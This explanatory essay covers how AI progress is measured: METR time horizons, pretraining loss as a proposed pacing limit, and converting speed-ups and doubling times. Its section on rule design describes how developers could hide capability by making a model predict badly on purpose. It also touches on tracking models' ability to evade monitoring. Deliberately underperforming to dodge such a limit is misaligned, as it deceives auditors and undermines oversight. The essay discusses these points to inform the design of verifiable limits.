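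Long tasks are also harder to measure because they may be divisible into shorter ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could split them up. Cotra argues that most projects lasting months can partly be split up in the same way. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work usually benefits from a written plan and a division of labor. If so, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of "one year" would add little information. Cotra doubts that long projects can be split up completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring task length by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

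A three-year horizon also has no agreed meaning. It could describe an AI that completes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback. None of the tasks METR had used by January 2026 involved repeated exchanges with a person, so, as Kwa notes, the tests could not settle which meaning applies.

### The dispute over real research work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam extrapolated their time horizons from their ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, the method gives 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about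 12 minutes.

The success rates in OpenAI's October report, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, allow a rough check. The lower row below shows the result of fitting METR's formula to those two points. The upper row projects the February horizons of Opus 4.6 to October, assuming they double every four months.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, trend extended to October | 48 hours | 4.7 hours |
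| OpenAI's internal tasks, October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Ratio | 22 | 17 |

Both rows are crude and compare different companies' models. But the gap is around twentyfold at either success level, so Naam is right that it is large. The factor of 133 is less certain. Extending the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 to September in the same way gives about 4 hours, so nearly a factor of seven comes from converting ECI scores.

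The main reply is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, while real research is messier. METR itself found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Gaps of this size between types of task are also normal. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

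OpenAI and METR may also measure hours differently. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task it rates at two hours could be much longer by METR's standard.

Another objection is that some tasks given to agents may be impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% horizon would be 4.1 hours instead of 2.2, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

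These replies explain why real-world horizons are shorter, but not why the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. This may be because researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate at every task length. OpenAI could test this by running each new model on a fixed sample of real tasks.

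Until someone does, a benchmark horizon is poor evidence about how much research a company can delegate. METR largely agrees. Kwa writes that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require detailed records of how people spend their time when working with AI.

### What to report with a horizon

Task length is a useful unit largely because people can picture it. "Succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person two hours" means something to readers who would learn nothing from "150 on ECI", and programmers can compare it with their own week. But the familiar unit suggests more precision and breadth than the measurement has. Horizons are good for showing change by factors of ten over several years but poor for ranking two recent models, and Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

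A published horizon needs its success level, the type of task, an interval and the length of the longest task in the test. The last item tells readers how much of the interval is extrapolation. If there is room, the report should give the 80% horizon too and explain whose time the hours measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, an adequate entry would be:

On self-contained software tasks with automatic grading, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour. These hours measure how long a skilled person new to the task would take, not how long the model runs. No task in the test was longer than 30 hours.

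## Prediction loss as a unit for limits on AI development

Time horizons and fitted ability scales both depend on tests, and AI models keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which requires no tasks. He proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. It takes few resources to measure, and models have not reached a ceiling on it, but it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and nobody knows what level is dangerous.

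### One measurement on two scales

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They then teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, largely through reinforcement learning. Prediction loss describes only the base model.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, take the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next, take minus its natural logarithm, and average the results:

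loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token), and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30, so the perplexity is 10. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at each step would have the same perplexity.

Loss and perplexity are both familiar from forecasting. Loss is the logarithmic score, with each token treated as a forecast. Perplexity is the X when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is written as 1 in X. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.99 on some text and its successor has a loss of 0.76.

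| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, natural logarithms | 0.99 | 0.76 | 23% lower |
| Loss, base-2 logarithms (bits) | 1.43 | 1.10 | 23% lower |
| Perplexity | 2.69 | 2.14 | 21% lower |
| Geometric mean probability | 37% | 47% | 10 points higher |

The row in bits shows why researchers also call these models compressors. With an ideal code, 1,000 tokens of this text would take about 1,430 bits to store using the older model and about 1,100 using the newer one. Equal falls in loss cut perplexity by the same percentage, so another fall of 0.23 would cut it by another 21%, to 1.70. As with log-odds, the base of the logarithm matters. If 0.99 and 0.76 were in bits instead of nats, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.69.

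### How low can loss go?

Loss is a ratio scale in Stevens's terms, because zero means perfect prediction and changing the logarithm's base only multiplies every value by a constant. A statement such as "23% lower loss" is therefore meaningful, but it may not be useful, because no model can reach zero. An unknown share of the loss comes from text that even the best possible model couldn't predict with certainty, such as the name a programmer will give a new variable.

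| Lowest possible loss | Removable loss, before and after | Share removed by the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99, then 0.76 | 23% |
| 0.30 | 0.69, then 0.46 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 0.39, then 0.16 | 59% |
| 0.70 | 0.29, then 0.06 | 79% |

The floor can also change which of two gains looks bigger. The same fall could happen in two steps, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then from 0.86 to 0.76. With a floor of 0, the first step removes 13% of the removable loss left at its start, and the second removes 12%. With a floor of 0.60, the first removes 33% and the second 38%.

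### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so safety standards should track progress in prediction. On November 22 he published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He proposes that developers promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

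Two days later METR published an analysis of the data, which covered 13 models and a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

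The acceleration is harder to measure when the floor is unknown. If loss was typically 0.90 in the earlier period and 0.80 in the later one, progress as a share of removable loss (the loss above the floor) became 8 times as fast with a floor of 0 and 10.6 times as fast with a floor of 0.60. The new pace also can't last if the floor is high. At that pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to a floor of 0.60 in about a year.

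gw (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR overlooked the most ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the curve is steep in 2026 partly because it was so flat before. The fitted fall over the three years before the break and the nine months after it averages about 0.049 a year, less than a third of the rate after the break.

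The scores of individual models fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, although the second came nearly three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore build better predictors in early 2025 than most of those it later released, so the flat stretch partly reflects a choice of smaller models.

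Anthropic's curve is a useful comparison because the company had no such pause. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling before then. Catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's factor of seven, but there may also have been a real speed-up. We can test this by checking whether loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year once the backlog of research is used up.

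### Anthropic's reply

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that curve and a critique in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the evaluation, and a limit based on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

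His examples compare OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss (approximate) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had already acknowledged this limitation, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a limit on loss would achieve despite it.

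Kaplan also warns that each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can't compare Anthropic's numbers with OpenAI's. oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable. Comparing slopes still requires care, because a fall of 0.1 per token represents a different amount of progress on highly predictable code than on less predictable code. It is safest to compare each company's later slope with its own earlier one, because most differences in units then cancel.

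### Why the indices show no matching break

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss should appear in their test results. METR finds no break in trend at that time in either Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) or its own. As nostalgebraist observed, the ECI scores of OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and loss was nearly flat.

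No curve on which the index always rises as loss falls can fit both o3 and GPT-4.5, because o3 scores higher on the index despite its higher loss. If a curve did relate the two scales, with a given fall in loss adding fewer index points at lower losses, it would have to bend sharply. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, more than three times the ECI's recent trend. This calculation is crude because it uses a single pair of models and mixes two indices. But a floor on loss would probably bend the curve the other way, with each fall of 0.01 adding more points as less removable loss remains.

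Training after the first stage can explain the reversed order. In a December 5 research note described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out longer reasoning. Both indices let models write at length, so improvement in this skill can raise scores while loss stays flat. At OpenAI, the balance between lowering loss and making better use of longer reasoning has shifted over time. METR labels the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

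The explanation works well for 2024 but needs a coincidence in 2026. Suppose better prediction added 1 index point a year before the break and 7 after it. For the total to stay at 15 a year, the contribution from later training must have dropped from 14 to 8 at the same time. OpenAI may have moved people and computing power from later training to prediction, but there is no public evidence of this.

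The indices may be too noisy to show the break yet. If later training had kept adding 14 points a year, the total gain would have risen from 15 to 21 points a year, a difference of only 4.5 points after nine months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 spans 7 points. Researchers could get a clearer answer by testing the same models with a tight cap on output tokens. If METR's explanation is right, the break should appear in those scores.

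### Could the break be an artifact?

Loss is an average per token, so it changes when a developer changes the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually makes fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a file has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 0.947, even though the model predicts the file equally well.

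That increase of 0.047 would cancel two years of progress at 0.022 a year. An uncorrected switch of tokenizers could therefore have hidden real improvement before 2026 and exaggerated the ratio of seven. It can't have produced the sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file solves the problem, because that number is the same for every model.

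The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different worry, that recent models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this from 19 open-weight models. Perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and the choice among them barely affected his results. But he didn't test OpenAI's models or use its private code. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact, though he notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

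### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's main result quantifies Kaplan's first objection. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for tokenizers. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over a similar period, so progress would continue at about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) if loss stopped falling.

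If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The real slowdown would then be smaller, and the companies would have improved methods ready when the limit ended.

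The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, still supports a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good, though less good than other proposals. They accept that existing base models may already be strong enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They think this makes the rule incomplete but not harmful, because a first standard could be expanded to cover more.

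They respond to the problem of stored-up methods by arguing that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better training algorithms. The case against them rests on Kaplan's third objection. If reinforcement learning is the riskier way to gain capability, moving effort toward it could make things worse even if overall progress slows. Nobody has measured that trade-off, and Ivanov's estimate covers only speed.

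### What a rule would need

Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their base models do badly. This would be easy, because a few very bad predictions can raise the average loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero. Using a tiny probability instead of zero would be harder to spot. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its average loss rises by about 0.07, which hides more than five months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

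A rule therefore needs auditors who can read the training code and data and briefly retrain a model to recover a skill its developer has hidden. They would also have to decide in advance how to treat models that learn by predicting several tokens at once or by filling in missing text. Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for all companies. The set should be secret, so that nobody trains on it, and large enough that the margin of error is much smaller than the difference between successive limits.

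The harder requirement is a link between loss and danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The lack of such predictions matters a great deal for a series of limits that developers may cross one at a time, but little for the temporary halt at the current level that Larsen and colleagues have in mind, since they believe AI should slow down now anyway. Lowering the loss by 0.05 from 0.76 would remove 7% of the removable loss if the floor is 0 and 31% if it is 0.60, and nobody could tell from either percentage what the new model could do.

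Finally, the rule has to cover the finished model as well as the base model. Kaplan proposes tracking several things together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A version that meets these requirements might read:

No developer may train a base model that predicts the auditor's secret texts with a lower loss, measured in bits per byte, than the best model of January 1, 2027. After any further training, no model may score above that date's record on a named capability index when tested with a fixed limit on output tokens. Both limits apply until independent evaluators confirm that developers have passed the agreed monitoring test.

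## Speed-ups, growth factors and the axes of graphs

A limit on AI development is supposed to slow it down, so anyone who negotiates or checks a limit needs to know how fast development is going. Published figures on pace come as percentages of time saved, multiples of speed, doubling times, yearly factors and lines on graphs. Time saved converts exactly into speed, and a doubling time into a yearly factor, but most people do these conversions badly in their heads. A speed multiple can also be right for one part of the work but far too high for the whole.

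### Time saved and speed

If a tool cuts the time for a task by a fraction t, then

speed = 1 ÷ (1 − t), and in the other direction t = 1 − 1 ÷ speed.

| Less time | Speed | A 10-hour task takes | Such tasks done in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 10 hours | 10 |
| 50% | 2× | 5 hours | 20 |
| 75% | 4× | 2.5 hours | 40 |
| 90% | 10× | 1 hour | 100 |
| 95% | 20× | 30 minutes | 200 |

Time saved is the better unit when the amount of work is fixed, and speed is better when the hours are fixed. Raising the time saved from 90% to 95% saves only another half hour on a ten-hour task, but someone with an endless supply of such tasks finishes twice as many in the same hours.

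Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which the company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If the original code took an hour, the first model cut that to 20 minutes and the second to just over one minute. The first improvement saved more time on a single run (40 minutes, compared with a further 19 for the second), but the second added far more to the number of runs the same computer could complete. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs don't speed up this much.

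### Why people misjudge it

The best-known evidence comes from cars. American fuel economy figures give miles per gallon, which is a rate, like speed. The fuel needed for a fixed distance depends on the reciprocal of that rate, just as travel time depends on the reciprocal of speed. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a 12-mpg car with a 14-mpg one saves about 120 gallons, while going from 28 to 40 mpg saves only 107.

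Two researchers at Duke University named this the "MPG illusion" in 2008 and tested it in three experiments. In the first, 77 students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the difference in mpg, and 1% got the order right. In the second, 74 students said what they would pay for more efficient cars, and most also based their prices on the difference in mpg.

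The third experiment tested a remedy on 171 adults, who chose how a town should replace some of its cars. The town owned 100 cars that got 15 mpg and 100 that got 34 mpg, and could replace either the 15-mpg cars with 19-mpg cars or the 34-mpg cars with 44-mpg cars. The first plan saves about twice as much fuel (14,035 gallons a year against 6,684). It was chosen by 25% of the participants who saw mpg alone and 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. Because the participants who did better saw both units, the result supports printing the reciprocal alongside the usual figure.

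The psychologist Ola Svenson found the same mistake with time. *Pace yourself* describes a study in which people chose between two improvements to a production line. They preferred going from 50 to 120 units an hour over going from 30 to 60. On an order of 600 units, the first saves 7 hours (from 12 to 5) and the second saves 10 (from 20 to 10).

People seem to compare the ratios, here 2.4 against 2. *Decisions among time saving options* calls this the ratio rule and found that it led people to wrong choices about road travel. The same bias appeared in decisions about health care. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, Svenson's explanation is that everyday experience reinforces the rule, because it works when both options start from the same speed. In *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014) had people work through successive speed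 increases so that they could see the savings shrink. This practice reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A company that uses AI could easily make this mistake. Suppose two steps of a project originally took equally long, and AI has made one 5 times as fast and the other 3 times as fast. Raising the first speed-up from 5 to 12 times saves less time than raising the second from 3 to 6 times.

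People who report their own gains from AI may have similar trouble. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how long they would have needed without AI to produce the same value as they did the previous month. It also asked what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without AI. METR meant the two answers to be reciprocals, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half to the second question. The answers were noticeably inconsistent, which surprised METR, but the survey can't show whether respondents made arithmetic errors or read the questions differently.

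### The developer trials in both units

Researchers testing AI coding tools usually measure time and then describe the result as speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, although the developers had expected it to save time.

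METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The table converts both results, with 95% intervals in brackets for the first trial and METR's published confidence intervals for the second.

| | Change in time | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64× |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61× |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 1.32× |
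| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25× |
| Result, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84× (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22× (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04× (0.92 to 1.18) |

Taking 19% more time means working 16% more slowly. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2025 paper that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, but they report changes in time. This imprecision carries over when papers cite one another. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a task by about 21%. Becker and colleagues list this as a 21% speedup, but it is an increase in speed of about 27%. METR's follow-up reports a reduction in time as "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally would mean that AI slowed the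 developers down.

The follow-up is weak evidence whichever unit is used. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true gain was probably larger than the one it measured.

Averaging such results across people raises the same problem as averaging running times across computer programs. If AI halves one developer's time and doubles another's, average speed and average time both rise by 25%. Becker and colleagues avoided this by analyzing the logarithm of time, where the two changes cancel out.

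### A fourfold speed-up on half of the work

Suppose a programmer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four on meetings, planning and documents. AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same day's work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours, so the overall speed is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times the old one. In general,

overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up),

where the share is the fraction of the original time that AI speeds up. Even if coding took no time at all, the programmer would still need four hours, so the overall speed could only double. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, because its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

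The formula assumes that the programmer does the same tasks as before, but people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of the gain in a note on how people switch between tasks. The next table applies them to a programmer who spends half the day coding both before and after getting AI. METR calculated the rows for 2× and 5×, and the others use the same formulas.

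| Speed on coding | Old mix of tasks | Value produced | New mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.5× |
| 4× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.5× |
| 5× | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3× |
| 10× | 1.82× | 3.16× | 5.5× |

In the last column, the programmer still codes for four hours, but four times as fast, producing code that would once have taken 16 hours. With four hours of other work, the eight-hour day now produces what would once have taken 20 hours, or 2.5 times as much. Without AI, the programmer would never have written much of that code, so it is worth less than the time it would have taken. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". The middle column assumes that code and other work each become more useful when there is more of the other, with value equal to the square root of their product. Without some such assumption, we know only that the gain in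 value lies between the outer columns, and only if people judge AI's usefulness correctly.

Someone who asks "How long would this week's work have taken without AI?" is asking for the quantity in the last column. In METR's survey, the median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that AI cut the time seven METR staff needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks for which they used a coding agent. The note treats these figures as soft upper limits on productivity gains.

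### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent claimed about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Neither number measures how much faster AI itself is improving.

Kwa (2026) estimates what writing eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a formula for the remaining steps.

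| Quantity | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | reported by Anthropic | 8 |
| Output per researcher, if half their time went on coding | 8^0.5 | 2.8 |
| Progress in AI research, with the same computing power | 2.83^0.55 | 1.8 |
| Overall AI progress, if research drives two thirds of it | ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ | 1.5 |

The third row is lower than the second because experiments also need computing power, and faster staff don't add any. The fourth is lower again because about a third of progress comes from larger training runs. The second row exceeds Amdahl's limit of 2 because Kwa assumes extra code can partly replace other work. Kwa argues that some substitution must happen, because if other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who used their time sensibly would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. The estimate for researchers stays between about 2.75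 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code substitutes for other work.

The number of lines is a more doubtful input. Anthropic says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's 2025 trial suggests, very roughly, that developers with AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Dividing by that factor lowers the first row to 4.4 and the last to 1.3. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. The exponent of 0.55 is also a judgment. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the third row between 1.4 and 2.1.

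The claimed speed-up of staff can therefore be several times larger than the claimed speed-up of overall progress without contradicting it. Anthropic's safety threshold, as Cotra explains, concerns overall progress in capabilities, and so does METR's estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. By Redwood Research's formula, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. Kwa's central estimate of the staff speed-up in July was about 2.5 times. If Kwa's and METR's estimates are both right, then staff sped up a great deal by October, the formula understates what faster staff contribute, or something besides AI assistance helped.

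### Doubling times and yearly factors

Growth that multiplies by the same factor every year also has a constant doubling time:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months), and doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly factor).

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Yearly growth | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 900% | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 13 months |
| 4.6 months | 6 | 500% | 15 months |
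| 7 months | 3.3 | 230% | 23 months |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 41% | 6.6 years |

The third row gives the estimate by Ho and colleagues that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. Expressed as a saving, this means a developer can match last year's result with 83% less computing power. After two years the saving is 97%. The second year's sixfold gain adds only 14 percentage points to the saving, which can look like a slowdown.

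Readers can also mistake growth of 230% for a factor of 2.3, when it means 3.3 times as much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) avoids this by stating the growth in time horizons in three forms: a doubling every 7 months, growth of over 200% a year, and a factor of more than three. But the paper then says that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", which treats task length as if it measured capability itself.

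"Twice as fast" can mean that the doubling time halved or that the yearly growth factor doubled. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, says that growth became twice as fast when the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, and rightly specifies that this is on a logarithmic scale. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, raising it from 3.3 to about 10.8, whereas doubling the factor would raise it to only 6.6.

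Small errors in a doubling time also grow quickly. The 2026 paper extrapolates the 7-month trend to AI that is roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, which takes 12.3 doublings, or 86 months. Doubling every 4 months would give a factor of about 3 million over the same period. A doubling time of 3 to 5 months gives a factor of 5 to 16 in one year and 28 to 256 in two. Any forecast based on a doubling time should therefore report the range that its uncertainty produces at the final date.

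People usually make the opposite error and extend growth in a straight line, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. If a time horizon has just risen from 6 hours to 12 in four months, adding 6 hours every four months gives 30 hours a year later, while continued doubling gives 96. A doubling time is probably the easiest form to extrapolate without a calculator, because the reader only has to count doublings. Three doublings in a year multiply the horizon by eight, which is easier to work out than compounding 19% a month for twelve months.

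Logarithmic graphs can also help. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line that people can extend by eye. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic graphs helped people predict the course of an epidemic at growth rates of around 31%. Their predictions on these graphs also did not depend on how high the vertical axis went.

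### What readers make of a logarithmic axis

Other experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic were less encouraging. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see the country's cumulative deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Participants were asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, then answered a similar question about an invented disease, and finally predicted what total deaths would be one week after the experiment began.

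| | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right week, COVID-19 | 84% | 41% |
| Answered correctly, invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Made an accurate prediction | 41% | 30% |
| Average prediction | 63,429 | 71,250 |

The figures for the invented disease and for accurate predictions follow from the published regressions. A prediction counts as accurate if it falls within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast.

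The 10% is well below what guessing would give, so the graph misled people. When exponential growth slows, the line on a logarithmic axis flattens even if each week still adds more deaths than the last. Someone who reads that axis as linear will pick the wrong week. But the question was about the number of added deaths, which a linear axis shows directly. A question about which week had faster growth might have favored the logarithmic graph.

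Both groups guessed higher than the actual total of 54,256, so their predictions don't show the usual bias. Extending a logarithmic line straight is accurate only while the growth rate is steady. The epidemic was slowing, so a reader who extended the earlier, steeper part of the line would have guessed too high. This may be why the result differs from that of the study that found logarithmic graphs helpful.

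Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) objected that the logarithmic axis started at 0.1 deaths, which wasted space at the bottom and squeezed the part people needed to read. That may have made the graph harder to use, but it hardly explains an 82-point gap on the second question.

Romano and colleagues also report that the axis changed policy preferences, but their evidence for this is much weaker. People who saw the linear graph wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place and less willing to wear masks. None of the policy effects was statistically significant in a direct comparison of the two groups. These differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the graph. Because the axis itself affected understanding, adjusting for it can create differences that the random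 assignment did not produce. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* also found, in a Canadian experiment, that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement. Romano and colleagues mention a study by Ryan and Evers that did find an effect on policy preferences.

### Graphs of AI progress

A linear axis is a poor default for time horizons, despite these results. Anthropic gives the horizon of Claude Opus 3 as about 4 minutes in March 2024 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours two years later. On a linear axis 10 centimeters high, Opus 3 would be about half a millimeter above the bottom. Steady exponential growth also seems to turn sharply upward near the right-hand edge of a linear graph, whatever year the graph ends, so readers may wrongly think the growth rate has recently risen.

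A logarithmic axis shows whether the growth rate has changed, but it hides how much each step adds. The point halfway between 4 minutes and 12 hours is 54 minutes, but a reader who mistakes the axis for a linear one would read it as 6 hours. Labels such as "1 minute", "10 minutes" and "2 hours" are better than powers of ten, and a caption can explain that each major gridline is ten times the one below. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment on exponential growth bias with Lithuanian participants, describes the small tick marks between labels as especially important on a logarithmic axis. For a general audience, it makes sense to print linear and logarithmic versions of the graph side by side.

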